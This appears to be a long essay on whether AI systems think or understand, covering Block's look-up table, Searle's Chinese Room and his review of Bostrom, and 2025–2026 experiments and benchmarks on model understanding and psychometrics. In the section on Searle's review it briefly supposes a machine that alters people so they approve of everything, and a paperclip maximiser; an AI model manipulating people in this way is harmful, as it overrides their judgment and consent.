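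The list would be enormous. Block cited an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. He supposed, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The number of conversations is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

A smaller version of the machine stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. If the interrogator types half of the sentences, this version still needs 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block answered that the size doesn't matter, because defining intelligence as a capacity for sensible replies is a claim about the concept, and one conceivable counterexample would refute it.

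Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. We already judge people this way. If Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, his brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block's conclusion still allows for intelligent systems that work differently from us. He imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but process information quite differently, and he thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He ruled out only very simple processing, and he admitted that he couldn't say exactly what richer processing requires.

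Some critics have tried to defend a definition based on behaviour. Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, objects that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it isn't intelligent. The machine wouldn't know this morning's news, because its programmers finished the list earlier. Block points out that this doesn't show a lack of intelligence, since an intelligent castaway wouldn't know the news either. Another response, which Block credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is to require that a system give sensible replies without searching through exponentially many possibilities. This excludes the machine, but only by adding a condition about internal processing, and Block had argued that a definition needs such a condition.

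### The Chinese Room

Block argued against a definition of intelligence, using the simplest program he could find. Searle wanted to show that no program, however sophisticated, is enough for understanding. He had in mind programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, a program could correctly answer no, although this isn't stated in the story.

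Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a lot of Chinese writing and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in, and he identifies the symbols only by shape. The people outside know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, but he doesn't. With good enough rules and enough practice, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program can't be enough for understanding.

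The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rules and the paper, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He argued that he would then contain the entire system and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a system inside them understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thought experiment by David Cole that casts doubt on such assumptions. In it, each of Cole's neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing, but none understands English, although Cole does. The neurons might find it implausible that their activity produces someone who understands English, but they would be wrong. Searle may be equally wrong about what goes on in his head when he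 follows the rules.

The scale of the task also makes Searle's intuition less reliable. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for each fragment of a word it produces. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce that fragment. When we picture a man with a rule book, we imagine a much smaller task, and it is hard to know what to think about one of the actual size.

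In the robot reply, critics conceded that shuffling symbols isn't enough for understanding and proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle answered that, without his knowing it, some of the Chinese symbols he receives could come from the camera and some he sends out could move the legs. He would still be following the same kind of rules. Other critics proposed simulating every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replied that a man could do this by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

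Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. He thought that something made of other materials might also produce understanding if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He didn't identify these powers, so his argument can't establish which machines have them. At most, it shows that running the right program isn't enough evidence that a machine understands.

### Answers that no person knows

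These thought experiments describe only human-level performance. Block's machine talks like his aunt, and Searle's room answers like a native speaker. If the room instead produced a correct proof of a theorem that no mathematician had been able to prove, the man inside would understand it no better than he understood the hamburger story. Searle's main argument would therefore be unaffected.

The new proof changes the explanation of where the apparent intelligence comes from. Searle wrote that whatever meaning a computer seems to grasp exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. Block said that if his machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first. Nobody thought of the new proof first, so the room can't be repeating someone's idea.

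Turing had discussed a similar point made by Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing replied that machines often surprised him. He thought people who deny this wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. A programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what follows from them. Block agreed that if we gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as ours belongs to us and not to our parents.

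Block's programmers couldn't build a look-up table that surpasses everyone, because they couldn't write down answers that they didn't know. But Block added in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by "cosmic accident", and such an accident could include answers that nobody knows. In practice, we can ignore this possibility, because a random string of 100 letters and spaces has about one chance in 10¹⁴³ of matching a particular answer of that length.

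Exhaustive calculation is a more realistic way to fill a table, and chess programmers have used it for decades. Their programs start from every possible checkmate with a few pieces left on the board and work backwards, recording the best move in each position. In the early 1990s Lewis Stiller found endings with six pieces that take more than 200 moves to win. The chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote in *Stiller's Monsters* that a grandmaster would be no better at these endings than somebody who had learned chess the day before. A program that looks up its moves in such a table plays perfectly, and it works much like Block's machine. Superhuman performance in one domain therefore doesn't require anything Block would call intelligence.

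A stored table works for these chess endings because they have a manageable number of positions and the rules determine who has won. It wouldn't work for diplomacy or medical research, where no simple rule identifies the best move and there are far too many possibilities to list. Block's conversation machine, which has to imitate only one person for an hour, would already be too big to fit in the universe. A stored table therefore couldn't explain how a real machine surpassed people in virtually all domains. Such a machine would need a much more compact method, and whether every such method would count as thinking is a separate question.

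### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

In October 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". He argued that we needn't fear computers rising up to kill us, because they literally have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). This conclusion is much broader than that of the Chinese Room, which was about understanding.

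Searle distinguished features of the world that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, from observer-relative ones, such as money, which exist only because people treat them as such. When a person adds 2 and 2, the calculation is real regardless of what anyone else thinks. A pocket calculator only passes through a series of electrical states, which count as addition because people interpret them that way. In the philosopher Preston's reconstruction of the argument, computation consists of operations on symbols, but physics doesn't determine what counts as a symbol, so computation depends on an observer. A thought's meaning doesn't depend on an observer in this way, so computation can't produce it. On this view, a computer's intelligence is also observer-relative, because it exists only for the people who interpret the output.

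New Savanna's *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) calls this a semantic quibble, since a machine might one day argue the point with us whatever we call it. Luciano Floridi, whose book Searle discussed in the same review, made a more precise objection in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Whether something is food depends on who is eating it, but people can't turn sand into food by deciding that it is. Similarly, somebody has to decide which electrical signals stand for which chess moves, but once they have, no interpretation will make a losing program win. Even if computation is observer-relative, a machine can still do better than every person at a task.

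Searle also thought that a computer model of a brain wouldn't produce consciousness, just as a computer model of a heart doesn't pump blood. He may be right about consciousness, but the comparison is less convincing for intellectual work, because a proof from a simulated mathematician would still be a proof.

Searle accepted that behaviour is all that matters if we want a computer to fly aeroplanes or win at chess. But he argued that for a worry about a malicious superintelligence to be justified, the malice has to be real, and that it can't be real without consciousness. Hibbard replies that Searle is wrong, because the danger lies in what a machine does. For example, a machine that needs people's approval might alter them so that they approve of everything, without wishing them any harm. A commenter in *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also doubts that Searle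 has shown that computers lack motivation in the sense that Bostrom's argument requires.

Hibbard's reply is convincing, and Searle came close to admitting it. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as saying he can easily imagine robots programmed by a conscious person to kill every recognisable human in sight. Such robots would need no beliefs or desires of their own, and they would be just as deadly if the programmer had given the instruction by mistake. A paperclip maximiser doesn't need malice either, and a machine's lack of consciousness doesn't protect us if it can find and carry out effective plans.

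### Whether AI is already generally intelligent

In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen concluded in a *Nature* commentary that some existing AI systems were generally intelligent by reasonable standards that don't favour humans. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they started from the common idea of artificial general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accepted that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but thought clear cases are enough to guide us. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, despite its superhuman arithmetic.

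They argued that we judge other people by their conversation and their success at solving problems, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. They replied to several objections with examples. The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when asked a question, so intelligence doesn't require a system to set its own goals. We would regard an alien as intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, so intelligence doesn't require a body. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year, so slow learning doesn't rule out intelligence. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, would disagree about the chess masters.

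Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin returned to the look-up table, which could in principle handle any typed task without being intelligent. He also denied that treating people and machines differently is biased. When we call a person intelligent, we infer that intelligence best explains what they do, and it is relevant that they have a human brain and aren't copying from a phone. Similarly, a quick look is normally enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but not if we know that somebody has been making convincing imitations.

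Maudlin is right that information about how a machine works is relevant evidence. But Chen and colleagues can treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence without defining intelligence by it, and this evidence becomes stronger when a machine solves problems whose answers it can't have copied from anyone. Maudlin also wrote that language models prove that an unintelligent system that gives mostly good answers can be smaller than the visible universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

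Daniel Story found the commentary inconsistent because it first defines general intelligence by what humans can do, and then calls it anthropocentric to include tasks that need a body. An alien speaking to us by radio might be intelligent, but it couldn't do everything on a list of human tasks. Will Conner thought the oracle example did little to answer people who believe that general intelligence requires forming new goals and pursuing them as circumstances change. These objections are fair, and they mostly show that the commentary uses "general intelligence" sometimes to mean the full range of human abilities and sometimes to mean a broad range of abilities of any kind.

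Other critics responded in a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* The blog's editor, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, wrote that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because they learn from written judgments, which often leave out the real reasons for a decision. Another commenter saw no evidence that such models could produce original proofs. That point is out of date, since AI systems have now solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Leiter's objection could also stop applying as performance improves, and it presumably would not apply to a machine that met Bostrom's definition.

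Some objections would remain however well a machine performed. One commenter compared AI to a projectile fired from a huge cannon along a bird's flight path, and proposed comparing machines with people who use the same amount of energy and space. Another doubted that a language model is a single thing that could have intelligence, because nothing in nature separates one conversation with a chatbot from the next, or one version from another. This would be a serious problem for anyone asking whose thoughts a superintelligence was having. It matters less for comparing results, since people can compare what two companies achieve without deciding whether either has a mind.

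### Other kinds of understanding

If a machine surpassed every human without understanding things as people do, we might still say that it understood them in some other way. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer (2023) take this possibility seriously in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They report a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, of whom 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. They suggest that human understanding relies on concepts and compact causal models, which help people cope with unfamiliar situations. A system with access to vast numbers of statistical correlations might have a different mode of understanding, better suited to problems with a great deal of data. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes without reasoning as a biochemist would.

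This suggestion would extend the concept of understanding as well as the ways of testing for it, and could make the concept too broad. The chess table has a vast amount of information about endings and always finds the best move, but few people would say that it has its own mode of understanding them. To exclude the table, an account of machine understanding has to refer to what happens inside the machine, as Block argued.

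Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2025) propose such an account in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. Drawing on research that identifies what the internal parts of a model do, they distinguish three levels of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the different ways one thing can appear, for example by activating the same internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. It understands the state of the world if it also keeps track of changing facts, such as the positions of the pieces in a board game. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a general rule that connects them.

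A small network that learned a kind of clock arithmetic illustrates principled understanding. In ordinary clock arithmetic, 9 plus 5 is 2, and the network learned to do the same with 113 hours instead of 12. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others, as a look-up table would. After much more training, it began to get the other sums right too. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the network had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle. Block had said that he couldn't specify the richer processing that his machine lacked, and this network is a small but clear example of a system acquiring such processing.

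Searle would reply that the network still only manipulates symbols, and nothing in these findings suggests that it is conscious. But they do show that "understanding" can refer to something researchers can look for in a machine without first settling what consciousness is. Beckmann and Queloz don't conclude that language models understand as we do. A model often uses several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, some of them general rules and others crude shortcuts. It could have a principled understanding of addition and still use a shortcut to get a particular sum right, so a correct answer alone doesn't show which mechanism produced it.

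## Experiments on whether models that pass tests understand

Most experiments on machine understanding study a model's behaviour rather than its internal parts. Researchers start with a task that the model does well. They then change something that wouldn't matter to anyone who understood the task, or ask for something else that understanding would make possible. A child who has only memorised that seven eights are 56, for example, may be unable to say how many eggs fill seven boxes of eight. A good experiment also gives people the same questions, because people who understand something still make mistakes.

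*Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone, separates what someone does on a given occasion (performance) from the underlying ability that a test is supposed to reveal (competence). A tired speaker makes grammatical errors without having forgotten the grammar, and a student can guess the right answer without knowing the subject. Firestone argues that a machine may fail where a person succeeds because the two work under different limits, such as the finest detail each can see. He wants researchers to make these limits as similar as possible before drawing conclusions about competence.

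### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Examiners can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that the same questions are a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do.

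They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, into valid and invalid. Let *c* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that no person can answer correctly without having the correct interpretation. For every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

if *f* = *c* on the keystone, then *f* = *c* everywhere

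A model might answer the keystone questions correctly and still interpret the concept differently from how humans do. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. If it is common, human exams are a poor measure of understanding in machines, even if "understanding" means the same thing for machines and humans.

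"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested how often seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, could define a concept but not use it. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94 per cent of the time. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce an example, and just as often when asked to edit one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The models also made mistakes on about 28 per cent of items when sorting examples from non-examples. The paper reports this rate as 55 per cent because it doubles the error rate, so that pure guessing counts as 100.

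A related test checked nine models for self-consistency. Each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged its own work in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, did so less than 2 per cent of the time, so this kind of incoherence, at least, isn't inevitable in language models.

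Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people, but published examples of errors that they judged nobody who understood the concept would make. The lack of human results is a serious gap, because students often recite definitions they can't apply, and a poet who miscounts one syllable also departs from the correct interpretation. The researchers partly address this with a harder keystone, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept. The models' later answers improved only modestly. The experiment therefore shows that a good definition is weak evidence that these models can use a concept, but it doesn't show how much weaker that evidence is than it would be for people.

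### Correct answers and unintended rules

Other researchers ask which rule led a model to a correct answer. They often use puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC contains 480 fairly easy puzzles of this kind, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". According to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), people solved 91 per cent of them and GPT-4 solved 25 per cent.

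By 2025 the best model had caught up with people. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) counted only first attempts, which lowered the human score to 73 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored about 76 per cent when it received the grids as rows of numbers and could run Python code. The researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged by hand whether it was the intended one.

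In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but the code numbers are arbitrary labels, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. But about 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini also came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7 per cent for people.

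The human figure is uncertain because about 19 per cent of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. People also saw pictures rather than rows of digits. Someone given digits might well look for patterns in them, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. Firestone's advice applies directly. The experiment does establish that a high score on these puzzles doesn't prove that a model used the concept the designers had in mind.

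With images, by contrast, the models' scores understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 solved 29 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. Gemini solved 6 per cent and stated the intended rule for 24 per cent. The models often worked out the rule but failed to produce the right grid, sometimes because they misjudged its size.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer models by combining the ARC puzzles with the approach of Mancoridis and colleagues. For each of 400 puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, tell valid pairs of grids from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 per cent of the ordinary puzzles. But the five models tested each passed all five extra tests on only 21 to 58 per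 cent of the puzzles, and on 1 to 8 per cent of a set of 50 newly written ones.

Part of this drop is expected because a model has to pass every test. A model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time if the results were independent. But the extra tests also changed the ranking. Although Kimi K2.5 solved fewer ordinary puzzles than MiniMax M2.5 (63 per cent against 73), it passed all five tests almost twice as often (39 per cent against 21). So a model's success at solving puzzles doesn't reliably predict how well it can use their rules in other ways.

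Beger, Yi and Mitchell also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had already passed all five tests. When they gave it each of the five tests once more, it failed at least one in 25.5 per cent of trials. When they gave it a single test five times instead, it failed at least once in 20.2 per cent. Varying the tests exposed somewhat more failures than repeating one, but most failures on these puzzles seem to come from inconsistency rather than from a rule that the model could use in only one way. The researchers mostly ran the models on low reasoning settings, and they didn't measure how often people would pass all five tests.

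In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found similar inconsistency in models that anyone can download. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent.

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity and found that it grouped puzzles mainly by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, and less clearly by the concepts the designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside". Moving an object is an abstraction too, and it covers puzzles that look quite different. The model may therefore have useful general concepts that don't match the ones in the test. But the researchers haven't shown that the model relies on these groupings when it solves a puzzle.

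### Orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and predicted them very accurately, but he couldn't explain them. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

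They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. They then gave it a small amount of extra training to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which in Newton's theory is

*F* = *G* × *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A model that already relied on this law should need only a few examples. Instead its predictions were poor. When Vafa and colleagues searched for formulas that matched the predictions, they found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and ignored distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities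 recovered Newton's law every time.

Models trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello showed a similar problem. They often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the true board. The models had learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, but not enough for new tasks.

This test is stricter than asking for a definition because it measures what a model can learn next. But the model was small and had been trained only on orbits, so the result may not hold for a language model that has read physics textbooks. Failing the test also doesn't rule out intelligence, since Kepler would have failed it.

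In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the training method. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols, so the model started training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and varied how many past positions the model could see. When the model could see 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the forces less well. When it could see only two, its internal activity encoded the forces almost perfectly.

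The reason is visible in a standard approximation for short time steps:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A model given only two of a planet's positions has to compute the acceleration, and therefore the effect of gravity, while a model given 100 can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Fitting an ellipse also gave better long-range predictions because it is less sensitive to noise. Kepler's approach can therefore be the better one for a model to learn, even when it could have learned Newton's.

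The reply shows that this kind of network can represent gravitational forces, so the failure isn't inherent in the design. It doesn't show that the model would use that representation on a new problem. Liu and colleagues used simplified orbits and looked only for information they could extract from the model's internal activity with a simple formula. Vafa and colleagues had avoided that method because a network can contain information it doesn't use.

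A system can also identify the right law but predict poorly. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) tests AI systems in simulated universes, some with altered laws of physics. In five trials with altered gravity, the systems recovered the correct exponent four times but passed the test of long-range prediction only once. In five trials with an altered law of drag, they predicted motion successfully every time but recovered the exponent only once. The samples are tiny, and only 22 of the 60 planned trials had been graded, but the results suggest that neither ability guarantees the other.

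### Easy questions and consistency

The best models of late 2026 still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 such questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, and each family repeats the same task with different details. A family qualified only if at least three out of four people solved its original question.

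The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which requires 16 correct answers. On this measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent. Three models show how the errors differ:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Luna |
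|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one try | 97.8% | 95.6% | 74.8% |
| Correct at least once in four tries | 97.9% | 97.0% | 85.4% |
| Correct on all four tries | 97.5% | 93.8% | 60.9% |
| Correct on all 16 tries in a family | 92.4% | 80.5% | 25.6% |

The first three figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, are almost identical. It fails the same 2 per cent or so of questions nearly every time and gets the others right nearly every time. If its errors were random, it would answer a question correctly on all 16 tries only about 70 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next.

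Errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The models misjudged positions and directions, or miscounted overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Extra reasoning did little to help. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its consistency fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 points on visual ones. In another 8 per cent of wrong answers, the models accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle and missed the changed detail.

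People made mistakes on the exam, despite its name. Working without tools, they answered 91 per cent of the original questions in the final set correctly, a lower score than the best models got on the whole exam. Three out of four people left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence, but nobody would conclude from this that they didn't know what a capital letter is. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure people's consistency. If someone had an independent 91 per cent chance on each question, they would answer all four questions in a family correctly only 68 per cent of the time, even with one try at each.

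In a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on visual tasks (84 per cent) and worst on mathematical and symbolic ones (76 per cent), while the models did best on mathematical tasks and worst on visual ones. Questions were included only if at least one model from an earlier group had failed them, which exaggerates the models' weaknesses. The exam therefore doesn't estimate how often current models fail at everyday tasks, but it does show that their remaining errors follow a different pattern from people's.

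### Missing concepts or a different way of processing

Strange errors like these have two common interpretations. One is that they prove the model lacks a concept. If nobody who understood rhyme could write "ABAB" lines that don't rhyme, then a model that writes them doesn't understand rhyme, however well it defines the word. The other is that the model may have the ability but process information differently from us, so it fails where we don't.

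Much of the evidence for a different way of processing comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. A change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier label a dog as a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019) altered a large set of pictures in this way and labelled each one with the classifier's wrong answer. They then trained a new classifier on only these pictures, whose labels looked like nonsense to people. Yet the new classifier correctly labelled about 63 per cent of unaltered photographs in a test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10 per cent right.

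The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs, although people can't see them. The original classifier had made its mistake by relying on these patterns. This explains errors in image classifiers better than errors in rhyme, but it shows that a bizarre mistake can come from a method that usually works.

Human vision has comparable weaknesses. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them. Psychologists take this as evidence about how vision works, not as evidence that people lack the concept of length. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that adversarial alterations designed to fool image classifiers also led people to make more errors when they saw the pictures for less than a tenth of a second.

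These cases support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that a bizarre mistake alone doesn't rule out general intelligence. But we could use their view to excuse any failure unless we can specify which errors would count against a system.

The pattern of errors can help show whether a model lacks a concept or has something like an optical illusion. A model that lacks a concept should fail at most questions that require it, however they are presented, and should be slow to learn new tasks that depend on it. A model with something like an illusion should fail only when the input has certain features, and succeed when they change. In that case, people who face the same limits as the model should also make some of the same errors.

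Humanity's First Exam mostly fits the second pattern. When one of the 12 best models made any error in a family of questions, it usually got the other three versions right on every try. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, while the other three together accounted for 11. A general inability to reason about space would have affected all four. Something about that version is probably hard for these models to process, but nobody has identified what.

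The orbit experiment fits the first pattern. The model failed when it had to apply gravity to a new task, and a change in how one orbit was presented would not explain five different laws. The grid puzzles are harder to interpret. A simple experiment would replace the colours' code numbers with arbitrary symbols and give the same symbols to people. If the models scored as well as before and began to state the intended rules, the numbers had only interfered. If the models' scores fell sharply while people's didn't, the models had been relying on the numbers instead of the concept. If people who saw the numbers used them too, the original difference between models and people would have come from the format.

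The reason a machine fails affects how far it can be from superintelligence. A machine with no concept of containment would be unreliable wherever containment matters, and could perform worse than people across a whole domain, but one with the equivalent of optical illusions could outperform everyone in that domain and still fail on rare inputs. Such failures might be harmless most of the time, but an opponent could search for them, as people have done with superhuman Go programs.

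## What happens when AI models take tests built for people

Researchers have given language models university entrance exams, IQ tests and personality questionnaires, often reporting the results on the scales psychologists use for people. In 2024, for example, Huang and Li estimated the IQs of several models by giving them the Wechsler scale in Chinese. Correct answers can be counted the same way for models and people, but an IQ score is also meant to indicate the examinee's general intelligence. It does so for models only if the test relates to intelligence in models as it does in people, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance.

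Even IQ scoring assumes that the test-taker is human. Publishers compare each person's results with those of others the same age. Older people tend to do worse on timed tasks such as matching symbols, so the same answers give a 75-year-old a higher IQ than a 25-year-old. A model has no comparable age, so the researcher has to choose an age group for it, and the choice changes the score.

### Why the same score can mean different things

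Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain measurement invariance with an equation that psychologists often use for test scores:

*X* = α + λξ + ε

Here *X* is the score and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the examinee's level of the trait. The intercept α is the average score at a trait level of 0, and the loading λ is how many points each extra unit of the trait adds. The noise ε covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck or tiredness. Spearman's loadings lay between 0 and 1 because he worked with correlations, but λ can be any number when scores are in ordinary points.

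Suppose that people's average scores on a test follow *X* = 5 + 2ξ, and that AI models' average scores follow *X* = 9 + 0.5ξ. The same score then means different things in the two groups:

| Score | Trait level in a person | Trait level in a model |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 11 | 3 | 4 |

Anyone who reads the models' scores as if they were people's will overrate a model that scores 9 and underrate one that scores 11. The models' intercept might be higher because they saw similar questions in training, so even a model with a trait level of 0 gets many of them right. Their loading might be lower because the other questions depend mostly on something else, such as how well a model reads diagrams. Subtracting the same number of points from every model's score would not make the two groups comparable at every trait level, and subtracting 4 would do so only at a trait level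 of 0.

William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. A test is invariant if, for every trait level *y* and every group *g*,

*F*(*X* | ξ = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ = *y*)

where *F* is the distribution of scores. In other words, once we know an examinee's trait level, learning which group they belong to doesn't change the scores we should expect. The test in the example isn't invariant, because at a trait level of 2 people average 9 and models average 10.

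Nobody can observe ξ directly, so psychologists look at how the answers to different questions vary together, estimate the loadings and intercepts separately in each group, and check whether they match. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only the loadings to match. If the models' scores followed 9 + 2ξ, a 4-point gap between two models would mean the same difference in the trait as a 4-point gap between two people. But a person with the same score as a model would be 2 units higher on the trait. Ranking a machine above or below people on the trait therefore requires the intercepts to match too.

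### The case against human tests for AI

Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new ones for it. They compare current practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse. Similarly, a psychological test always produces a score, even if its questions work differently in models than in people or if models lack the trait it is meant to measure.

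Sühr and colleagues use a personality questionnaire as their worked example. In a sample of 470 people, the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so this trait accounted for about 36 per cent of the variance in people's answers. When they gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, which corresponds to about 6 per cent. They had to leave 18 of the 60 statements out of the analysis because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them every time.

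This comparison treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 individuals, which Sühr and colleagues admit is disputable. Differences between runs may be more like changes in one person's mood than differences between people. But other tests of models have also found problems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave a similar questionnaire to three models. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, and their answers lacked the five-factor structure found in people. An earlier paper by Sühr's team, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), concluded that either models don't have human personality or the tests measure something else in them.

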